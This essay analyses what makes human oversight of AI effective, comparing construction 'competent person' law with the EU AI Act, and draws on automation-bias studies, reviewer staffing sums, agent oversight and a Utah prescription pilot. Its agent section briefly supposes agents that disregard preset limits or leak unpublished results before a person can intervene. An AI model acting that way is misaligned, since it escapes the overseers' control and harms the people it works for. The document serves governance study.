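# What makes a legally designated human overseer competent: construction safety law and the oversight of AI

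## What the law asks of a competent person and of an AI overseer

In US construction safety law, a competent person is someone who can recognise the hazards of a particular job and has the authority to correct them promptly. Federal rules require employers to have such a person oversee trenches, scaffolds and other dangerous work. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, creates a similar role. An organisation that uses AI for something consequential, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, will have to assign people to oversee the system and give them the means to step in.

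Both roles exist so that somebody is watching and can act, but the law has worked out the competent person's role in more detail. US regulators have spent decades answering questions about who counts as competent, for what, and who decides. The AI Act addresses the same questions in a few words, and the duty to assign overseers does not start until December 2027.

### The competent person in US construction law

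The construction rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, define a competent person at 29 CFR 1926.32(f). According to OSHA's *Competent Person* page, the person must be "capable of identifying existing and predictable hazards" in the surroundings or working conditions, and must have "authorization to take prompt corrective measures to eliminate them".

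Existing hazards can already be seen, such as water standing in a trench or a scaffold with a plank missing. A predictable hazard has yet to develop, as when a trench is dry but rain is due overnight and the soil will not hold once it is wet. Spotting a predictable hazard takes more knowledge because nothing is wrong yet. The word "capable" concerns what someone can do, and the definition mentions no diploma, licence or minimum hours of training.

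A competent person needs authorisation before the hazard appears, or the correction will not be prompt. On a plain reading, a foreman who sees a trench wall cracking but must phone the office before clearing the trench lacks the authority of a competent person. Recording the crack in a log is not enough either, since the measures have to eliminate the hazard.

How much a competent person must know depends on the task. OSHA (1992) uses excavation as an example in a letter to a member of the public. Such letters interpret existing duties and cannot create new ones. The rules require a competent person to inspect excavations daily, and that person needs specific training in soil analysis, protective systems and the excavation standard. OSHA does not consider anyone without this training capable of identifying trench hazards, however experienced they are in other work.

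The federal commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations made the same point in *Secretary of Labor v. Ed Taylor Construction Co.* It noted that employees whom a company had designated as competent persons might be well qualified to spot other hazards at the same workplace and still not be competent persons for the hazard at issue. Competence is therefore specific to the hazard, and someone competent for a trench may not be competent for a scaffold.

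A scaffold instructor named Douglas Holman asked OSHA, in effect, who decides that someone is a competent person. He told students that passing his six-day course would not by itself make them competent persons, but a magazine advertisement promised that a one-day class would. OSHA's reply, *Requirements for being designated a competent person under Part 1926 Subpart L* (2005), supported Holman. The employer must select the person by capability, and a course may cover too little or test too weakly to establish that capability. A course also cannot confer authority, which "can only be provided by the employer", so a competent person who changes jobs does not keep it.

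OSHA's rules also define a "qualified" person, who is easy to confuse with a competent one. A qualified person has shown, through a degree, professional standing or long experience, an ability to solve technical problems in the field. A typical example is the engineer who designs a trench's shoring. OSHA wrote in 1992 that such a person might have more technical expertise than the competent person, but not necessarily expertise in recognising hazards or the authority to correct them. One individual can be both. But an employer that appoints its best engineer as the competent person, and assumes that this expertise and authority will follow, has filled the role of qualified person instead. A company could make the same mistake by appointing its best machine-learning engineer to oversee an AI system.

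### Duties on organisations and duties on people

British construction law starts with whoever controls the project. Under *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, the client is any person for whom a project is carried out. If a project involves more than one contractor, the client must appoint in writing a principal designer, who has control over the phase before building starts, and a principal contractor, who manages the building phase. Both are dutyholders, meaning people or organisations with a legal safety duty, and in practice they are often companies. Regulation 8 requires an appointee to have the skills, knowledge and experience for the role and, if it is an organisation, the "organisational capability".

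Under the regulations, designers and contractors must not accept work they are not competent to do, and whoever appoints them must take reasonable steps to check that they are competent. A commercial client that fails to appoint a principal designer or principal contractor must carry out the duties of that role itself.

Ireland uses the American term "competent person" for a role closer to the British one. Under section 17 of the *Safety, Health and Welfare at Work Act 2005*, in the Law Reform Commission's edition, anyone who commissions a construction project must appoint in writing "a competent person or persons". They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the project is safe to build and later to maintain. The role covers the whole life of a project, whereas an American competent person may be responsible for one trench. Irish statutes ordinarily count a company as a "person",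 so the appointee need not be a human being.

A duty on an organisation can cover things that only the organisation controls. For example, the British client must allow sufficient time and resources for the project, which no site foreman could do. The organisation also remains after the foreman resigns, and a regulator can fine it. But it relies on its staff to inspect a trench, and when all of them share that duty, each can assume that somebody else is doing it. Naming an individual settles who inspects and who stops the work. That person still needs the organisation's support, because without it they have the responsibility but lack the means to carry it out.

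The American arrangement combines the two. The employer keeps the legal duty and must find a capable individual and empower them. The AI Act has much the same structure, but with two organisations, the provider and the deployer, in the employer's place. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, defines a deployer as a person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. For example, a software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and a retailer that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

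### What the provider must make possible

The oversight duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes listed in the Act or built into certain regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, recruitment software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat human oversight as a condition of complying with the high-risk rules, so having a person oversee a system does not exempt it from them.

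Article 14 is mainly about the product. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, high-risk systems must have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way they have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. Paragraph 4 then lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

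- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and deal with them;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools exist for that;
- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
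- intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The provider must make all of these possible, but Article 14 does not require anyone to check whether a given overseer can do them. The item on automation bias is the weakest, because a person can be aware of the tendency and still approve everything.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This double check is not required for police, migration, border or asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

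### Whom the deployer must assign

Paragraph 2 of *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires the overseers a deployer assigns to be natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the support they need. "Natural persons" means human beings, so the overseer cannot be a firm, though a British principal contractor can.

The articles define none of the four nouns. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, repeats the wording on competence without explaining it. Recital 91 adds that competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy, though since 2026 the Act's separate literacy duty no longer obliges anyone to guarantee a specific level. The Act has no equivalent of OSHA's statement that the person in charge of a trench must understand soil. A hospital and a bank could disagree about whether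 "necessary competence" requires knowledge of medicine or lending, of statistics, or only of the software.

The most important word is "authority", which has at least two plausible readings. On the narrow reading, the overseer may reject an individual output, as when a recruiter moves an applicant back onto the shortlist after the software has ranked them last. On the wide reading, the overseer may also take the whole system out of use, for example after noticing that it ranks a whole group of applicants last. Article 14(4) suggests the wide reading, since the provider must make both overriding and stopping possible. Article 26 is less clear. Paragraph 5 requires the deployer to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities when it has reason to think the system may present a risk. That duty falls on the organisation, and the paragraph leaves open whether the overseer may suspend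 use alone. Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities, which a deployer could cite to defend a narrow grant of power.

OSHA's answer to Holman applies almost unchanged to AI oversight. A provider that installs a stop button still cannot authorize a deployer's employee to press it.

"Support" could mean time, colleagues, access to logs or backing from management. Article 26(2) also doesn't require the assignment to be in writing or set a ratio of overseers to systems or decisions. It has no equivalent of the British rule for a vacant post, so if a deployer breaks the law by assigning nobody, no one becomes the overseer by default.

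Some of this vagueness is defensible. The Act covers exam marking and surgical robots, and no one description of competence would fit both. The American definition is just as general, but the standards for particular hazards, the letters and the decided cases make it usable. AI oversight still mostly lacks this kind of detailed guidance.

### When the duties start

Neither article applies yet to deployers or providers. The high-risk rules, which include Articles 14 and 26, were originally due to apply to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed that date through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The rules now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August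 2028.

The Act makes a large exception for systems already on the market on those dates. It will apply to their providers and deployers only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that keeps using an unaltered CV-sorting tool from before December 2027 will have no duty under Article 26(2) to assign anyone to oversee it. If the provider lawfully sold one unit before the date, later units of the same design are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not their design has changed.

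The amendment treats machinery separately. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and the amendment lists the provisions those requirements must reflect. The list includes Article 14, on designing systems for human oversight, but not Article 26, which covers assigning people to oversee them. A safety system in an excavator may therefore have to be designed for human oversight without any AI rule requiring the site operator to assign an overseer.

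### Guidelines and standards

The European Commission's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice from January, announced guidance during the year on a broad range of questions about high-risk systems. The July amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include both oversight articles, but sets no date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's survey of 30 July, lists draft guidelines on high-risk classification and final ones on transparency, but none on human oversight.

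If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. By that update, one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

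Human oversight is among the unfinished ones, though the German standards institute DIN published a draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) goes well beyond the Act's wording. It lists clauses on how quickly a person must react, overload, reviewing who holds oversight assignments, testing for automation bias, and training material for the "designated persons" who oversee the system. The only clause with competency in its title concerns the people who review remote biometric identifications.

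The standard is also limited by its intended readers. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing for the same draft, describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which means providers. The finished standard may well explain how a software firm should build for oversight but leave the retailer that buys the software to work out what "competence" and "authority" mean.

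The standard could be published quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets an AI standard skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. If they use it here, objections from the 2026 consultation will not change the first edition. A separate international draft, in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026, but international guidance does not by itself carry the presumption of conformity.

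Until one of these texts is final, a deployer preparing for December 2027 has only the words of the Act and whatever it can borrow from older fields. The Act comes closest to the construction definition on the power to reject a single output. It differs most on foresight, speed and the removal of the cause.

| Construction law | AI Act counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Can identify existing hazards | Art. 14(4)(a) and (c): monitor the system, notice malfunctions, interpret output | The provider must make this possible; no duty to test the overseer's ability |
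| Can identify predictable hazards | Art. 14(4)(a): understand the system's limitations | No express duty on the overseer to anticipate failures |
| Competent for the specific task | Art. 26(2): "necessary competence" and training | No content for any particular use |
| Has authority to correct | Art. 26(2): "authority"; Art. 14(4)(d) and (e): override and stop | Unclear whether it covers one output or the whole system |
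| Corrects promptly | Art. 14(4)(e): stop button or similar procedure | No reaction time for the overseer |
| Eliminates the hazard | Art. 14(4)(d) and (e): reject the output or halt the system | The overseer can stop a faulty system but has no stated power to have it repaired |
| Employer selects and empowers the person | Art. 26(2): deployer assigns natural persons | No written appointment and no default overseer |

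## Deciding whether a person can oversee the system, and how many people it takes

Before a deployer appoints an overseer, it needs to know whether anyone could do the job. If a system's errors are invisible even to a careful reader, or come faster than anyone can read, even the best-qualified person will provide only nominal oversight, meaning oversight that exists in documents but cannot change what happens. Article 26 of the AI Act nevertheless assumes that suitable people will make a difference once the deployer has assigned them. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin criticizes oversight laws generally for requiring a person to be present and presuming that the person is able to oversee the system.

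### What an overseer needs

An overseer can prevent harm only if they can perceive the hazard, have time to act on it, and have some means of acting that works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a fuller version. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and call an overseer effective if and only if the person meets four conditions:

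- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it;
- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

Knowledge that arrives after the harm is useless, though time is not a separate item here. Self-control includes attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Appointing someone more conscientious would not solve that problem, because the job itself causes it.

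How much power the overseer needs depends on the system. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button. For software that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. The overseer has no real power if the button does not work or if nobody acts on the overseer's objections.

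Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing another. A senior engineer with authority to shut down the whole system cannot use that authority to stop an error that nobody can see. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 article on medical responsibility, applies the same reasoning to hospitals, arguing that a clinician who lacks any of the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence needed to challenge a system's output cannot meaningfully supervise that system.

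### A trench, a benefit decision and a software agent

A trench meets the conditions well. The competent person can measure its depth and the angle of its walls, test the soil by hand, and see water or cracks. They inspect the trench before anyone climbs in, which leaves time to fix problems, and they can order everybody out if a wall starts to crack later. Inspection does not replace shoring and sloping, because walls sometimes collapse with little warning.

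Suppose next that software decides who qualifies for housing benefit, and an official reviews its decisions. A wrong refusal looks much like a right one, with a name, a result and a plausible reason. The official can often find the error by comparing the stated income with the payslips in the file, but this takes work. If the software refuses too many people from one group, that won't show in any single file, so somebody also has to check the totals. Time is less of a problem, since most claims can wait a day, though a claimant facing eviction may not be able to. The official must have the means to reverse a refusal, and somebody must be able to pause the software if the totals look wrong. A person can oversee this system, provided that the employer pays for the checking.

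A software agent is much harder to oversee. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as changing code or answering mail, without asking permission at each step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she has real oversight but loses most of the benefit of delegating. She can keep that benefit by looking only at overall patterns, but by the time she notices a problem, the agent may already have sent unpublished results to a journalist, and a stop button cannot recall the email. Damage may also come from many actions that each look harmless.

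### Where the construction analogy breaks

The analogy between construction and AI oversight works for the overseer's knowledge and authority. It fails mainly in detecting problems, because many AI errors look like correct output, whereas an inspector can measure a trench wall against a standard.

Samsami (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, explains why this happens with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models produce the most probable continuation of a text. Unless a developer connects the model to a source of documents, it looks nothing up, so it can describe a building-code provision fluently and confidently without consulting the code. If the description is wrong, a reader cannot tell from how it is written. Connecting the model to documents helps only partly. Samsami cites a test in which commercial legal research tools built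 this way still produced false material on 17% to 33% of queries.

A less obvious difference is that the competent person looks at the soil in a trench and forms a view, while the overseer of an AI system usually starts with the system's answer on the screen. A reliable system makes this worse because it gives the overseer little practice in finding errors. Bauer (2026) writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for AI-assisted work, that the capability Article 14 demands "decays precisely when the system is good".

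Htin describes an extreme case in which a hospital buys software because it detects patterns in scans that no human eye can see. A clinician asked to verify the software's result could not do so by looking at the scan again, though a biopsy might settle the matter.

The analogy holds again where the overseer can check the system's output against something outside it. US bridge-inspection rules, Samsami reports, require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection. If software rates the bridge's condition, the team leader can check the rating by looking at the steel. A benefits official who has the payslips can make a similar check, but one who has only the software's summary cannot.

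### Experiments on automation bias

Bauer cites a 2023 randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made with AI assistance. Each clinician looked for torn ligaments in the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without. Beforehand, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

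The 45.5% is a share of errors, not of all readings. Clinicians made 290 errors across 8,000 readings with the AI's help, and in 132 of these a clinician who had been right without the AI accepted its wrong suggestion. In another 833 readings the AI corrected a clinician's mistake. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, so the help was worth having for patients.

The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and these cases are more useful for judging oversight. The study's figures imply that clinicians still gave the right answer in roughly two-thirds of them. When they had read one of these cases correctly unaided, they switched to the AI's wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The clinicians were therefore a partial safeguard, and they did not know when they had failed. All 20 whom the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

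*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A deployer that relied on very experienced readers would still have missed more than half of the wrong ratings.

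These numbers do not transfer directly to a working hospital. The researchers made up the AI's suggestions, and few hospitals would keep software that was wrong in 30% of cases. That error rate might have made participants more suspicious than they would be in practice, or the artificial setting might have made them less careful. Still, the experiment shows that trained people can abandon a judgement they would have made correctly on their own.

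Explanations of a system's output should give the overseer better access to its reasoning, but they only slightly reduced the harm from biased advice in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Among clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states, systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a newer system, an advanced language model, followed it even when it was wrong.

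The bias also exists outside medicine. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of software that preselects job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's advice.

But people sometimes trust machines too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Information about the patient's context, which the AI did not have, did improve it. This suggests that a human overseer is most useful when they know something the system does not, which is a better reason for having one than a general belief in human judgement.

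#### Where oversight worked

Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch the errors of automated systems. They also describe a way of dividing work between software and people that has raised accuracy on some tasks. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. In uncertain cases, the set has several answers and a person chooses among them.

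Another approach is to withhold the AI's advice where it tends to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a range of uncertain outputs in which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They estimated from the existing answers, without running a new trial, that hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range would have cut automation bias by 41.7%. A simulation published in January 2026, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also found that withholding poor predictions could make a human and an AI together perform better than the human alone. Withholding helped most when the human was stronger than the AI, and showing every prediction was better when the AI was stronger.

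Most other remedies have less direct evidence behind them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 survey of reviews, found that the reviews generally recommended measures such as explanations and training against automation bias without assessing how well they worked. Measures that make the reviewer stop and think have somewhat better support, and Samsami cites an experiment in which they measurably reduced overreliance.

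### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a critic of the way governments use algorithms, drew a harsher conclusion in 2022 from an analysis of 41 policy documents. If people cannot reliably do what oversight policies expect, Green argued, the policies not only fail but also give flawed systems unearned legitimacy. An agency that wants to use doubtful software can answer its critics by adding a human reviewer, who then takes responsibility for the software's decisions without the information, time or standing to control them. Sterz and colleagues also acknowledge the irony that organisations often buy such software to improve on human judgement, then rely on that judgement to catch the software's mistakes.

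Green's alternative is for institutions to show that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on them to do it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, with successes as well as failures, and that researchers increasingly understand what helps people notice errors. They add that lawmakers already require oversight, so somebody has to work out how to make it effective. The first point is a fair correction. The second is a good reason to study oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight works, and a deployer could cite it while doing what Green describes.

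Htin would keep the human reviewer but put more of the burden on companies. Under this proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. A court using a risk score, for example, might require judges to enter their own reasoning before they see the score. Developers would have to show that people can oversee their product.

Neither Green nor Sterz and colleagues claim that oversight always works or always fails, so their positions are closer than they first appear. They disagree about what to do while nobody knows whether it works. Green would hold the system back until there is evidence that it does, which the AI Act does not require. Bauer notes that regulators also cannot easily verify an overseer's capability. They can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but that is poor evidence of what the person can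 do. Given how badly good radiologists did with wrong suggestions, Green's approach of requiring evidence before appointing an overseer seems safer. If the evidence is unfavorable, the deployer can still narrow the task, change how the system presents its output, or decide not to use it.

### How many reviewers

A system that people can oversee in principle may still produce more than they can read. The number of reviewers needed is the number of cases a day times the minutes each case needs, divided by the minutes one reviewer can work in a day, rounded up.

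A benefits office whose software makes 400 decisions a day, each needing six minutes to check, has 40 hours of checking to do every day. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, the office needs seven reviewers. If it appoints only one, that person has 54 seconds per case, enough to read the result and the stated reason but not to open the file and look at the payslips. Disputes over insurers' rapid claim reviews are about the same gap between the time reviewers get and the time they need.

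| What the office reviews | Hours a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, six minutes each | 40 | 7 |
| Every decision, ten minutes each | 67 | 12 |
| Every decision, by two people separately, six minutes each | 80 | 14 |
| A quarter of decisions, six minutes each | 10 | 2 |
| A random tenth, six minutes each | 4 | 1 |

These are minimums because they leave out holidays, sickness, busy days and the time it takes to correct errors. If reviewers are away 15% of the time, eight are needed instead of seven.

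The minutes per case matter most, and an employer can easily set them too low. In the knee experiment, clinicians spent an average of 14.0 seconds on a scan without the AI and 9.4 seconds with it. Those with no special training in sports medicine nearly halved their time, from 16.1 seconds to 8.9. Some of that saving may be real efficiency, but an employer that times its reviewers while the AI's answer is on the screen will partly measure how long it takes to agree. It would do better to time people working out the answer for themselves.

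Samsami argues that organisations should state review capacity as a number, alongside the volume of output it has to cover. An auditor could check "seven reviewers for 400 decisions a day, at six minutes each" against staff rotas and system logs, but could not judge capacity from "human review" alone. This is a sensible minimum, though the AI Act does not require it. An auditor can use the figures to identify cases where oversight is impossible, as with the lone reviewer and the 54 seconds, but not to establish that oversight works, since seven people with plenty of time could still approve everything. Samsami accepts this and holds that an oversight control must be shown to be effective.

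Even enough reviewers to check every decision will not catch every error. Suppose 5% of the office's decisions are wrong, which is 20 a day. If its seven reviewers do as well as the knee clinicians and catch two errors in three, about seven wrong decisions will still go out every day. A single reviewer who checks a random tenth will see only about two of the 20. Sampling can show that something is wrong with the system, but it will miss most of the people the system has harmed.

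### Reviewing the work of agents

Agents increase the size of each case as well as the number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, the length that models can manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a 27-hour task needs 2.7 hours of review. An agent that finishes 20 a day would then need 54 hours of review a day, or nine reviewers working six hours each. They would have to check the work carefully, because models fail about half the time on tasks of that length. Automatic tests can do much of the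 checking where the answer is easy to test, but they help less with a legal opinion or a reorganised filing system.

Samsami notes that when several agents work together, each may have a competent human owner while nobody is in a position to see one agent pass an error to the next, which then treats it as fact. Counting the reviewers per agent would not reveal this problem, so someone also needs to be responsible for watching the hand-offs.

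Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the oversight before the agent starts. The person responsible writes down what the agent may do, what it must not do, which values it should respect, and when it must stop and ask. The agent works within those limits, and afterwards the person inspects the logs and revises the instructions for next time. In the correspondence example, the research leader might let the agent schedule meetings freely but require her approval for any message to a journalist.

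This reduces the number of people needed. If an agent takes 4,000 actions a day and refers 2% of them to a person, at six minutes each, reviewing the referrals takes eight hours and two people. Checking all 4,000 would take 400 hours and 67 people. The saving depends entirely on the agent referring the right 2%. Baum and colleagues recognise that the limits may be badly written, the agent may misunderstand or disregard them, and the later inspection may miss what went wrong. They also discuss the danger of an illusion of control. Their paper is a philosophical argument, so whether people can write adequate limits in advance still needs to be tested.

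It is also unclear how well the law fits this approach. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the AI Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to run largely on their own. Baum and colleagues think that setting limits in advance is arguably compatible with Article 14. On a cautious reading, a deployer of a high-risk agent can use advance limits to reduce how often a person must step in, but someone must still be available when the agent asks, with enough time to answer properly.

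### Utah's acne-prescription pilot

Few real deployments state their review arrangements in numbers. One that does began in Utah in October 2026, when the state let a company called Nolla Health use AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physician review would take place in three stages. The fullest description is in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's own account:

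| Stage | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes directly; a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | Not stated |

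To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

The pilot does well on the conditions for oversight. A dermatologist can look at photographs of a face and judge the treatment without relying on the AI's conclusion. The program covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. These limits matter from the second stage on, when the physician may see a prescription up to a week after the AI issues it. A week's delay will usually leave time to correct a mistake with a skin cream, but it might not with a blood thinner. The workload is also manageable at first, since 100 patients over four weeks is about five each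 working day.

Meeting these thresholds is weaker evidence than it sounds. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and with 500 patients it could be as high as about 0.6%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, but using the same thresholds for a riskier drug would not be.

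A 10% sample can also miss uncommon errors. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 prescriptions has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the wrong ones. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with errors that patients notice.

Utah had already used a similar design in a pilot that lets AI renew existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of roughly 10%. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had not consulted it before going ahead, warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and recommended suspending the program immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must refer complex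 or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can request a human review at any time. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the staged design, under which human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

People who see hundreds of correct prescriptions in a row will probably stop looking closely. It is therefore reasonable to review fewer cases as evidence of the AI's reliability accumulates, if somebody can increase review again when the evidence changes. A new version of the AI or a different group of patients would be a good reason to go back to checking every case.

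The contract for the acne pilot leaves the company responsible for this work. The Utah Department of Commerce's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla Health to have the expertise and money to run the system responsibly and an effective plan for monitoring its risks. The company must follow the oversight methods in its own proposal and can change them only with written approval signed by all parties. It also may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes, which gives it a financial as well as a contractual reason to employ enough physicians.

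## Choosing where the overseer sits in the organisation

Once a deployer knows that people can oversee its system, and how many overseers it needs, it has to decide where in the organisation to put them. An overseer on the team using the system sees problems early and can act on them, but has the same deadlines as the rest of the team. Someone from outside the team can object more freely, but may learn of a decision only after it is final.

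British construction law has tried both positions. Since 1995 it has required someone to co-ordinate safety while a building is being designed, and the government has revised that role twice because it was disappointed with the results.

Designers create many of the hazards that builders later face. If an architect puts ventilation equipment at the edge of a flat roof, people will have to work near that edge to install and repair it, though the architect can easily move it while the roof is still a drawing. A 1992 European directive therefore required a safety co-ordinator for the design stage of projects with more than one contractor. *Performance Barriers for Coordination of Health and Safety during the Preconstruction Phase*, a 2023 study of the British role, points out that the directive did not specify which profession should do the job, so each country had to choose.

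### The planning supervisor

Britain first chose a "planning supervisor". The client appointed this person or firm, which did not have to be one of the project's designers. The planning supervisor had to see that designers took safety into account and co-operated on it, but the designers kept control of the design. Morris (2016), in *CDM Regulations*, calls the role "confusingly titled", and planning supervisors did not supervise building work.

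In 2000/01, 105 construction workers in Great Britain died from injuries at work, the most for over a decade, and the government called the industry to a summit. A review of the regulations followed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later listed the concerns that emerged in its *Consultation on replacement of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* (2014). They included "the failure of the planning supervisor role", complicated rules, bureaucracy and too little focus on clients.

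Clients probably had a large part in that failure, though the consultation does not explain it. Morris reports that people who held the successor role blamed its troubles on bad habits clients had picked up under the planning supervisor. The early regulations also let a client transfer its criminal liability to an agent, as HSENI, Northern Ireland's regulator, noted when the law changed. A client that had done so had less reason to listen to safety advice.

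### The CDM co-ordinator

In April 2007, new Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, known as CDM, replaced the planning supervisor with a CDM co-ordinator. The co-ordinator kept the old role's main duties and also became the client's adviser. According to the regulator's impact assessment, HSE's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)* (2014), most clients had little experience of buying construction work. The co-ordinator was meant to help them choose competent contractors and keep information moving. For example, if only the client knew where cables ran under the site, the co-ordinator had to get that information to the designer and the contractor. Co-ordinators still had no control over the design, and by default they came from outside the project team.

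HSE's evaluation of the 2007 regulations was one of the largest it had carried out on a law already in force. After a pilot in 2009, consultants began the main study in 2010, using a long questionnaire, structured interviews, focus groups and workshops. An industry working group and HSE inspectors contributed separately. HSE's *Evaluation of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* reported fairly good results for the regulations as a whole. Design, management and site practices had improved between 2006 and 2010, and respondents rated the benefits above the costs.

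The co-ordinator did less well. Many in the industry thought the role produced paperwork and added little. The median cost of the role, from about 140 responses, was £3,150 per project, including £350 for co-ordinating the safety of the design work and £610 for collecting and passing on information.

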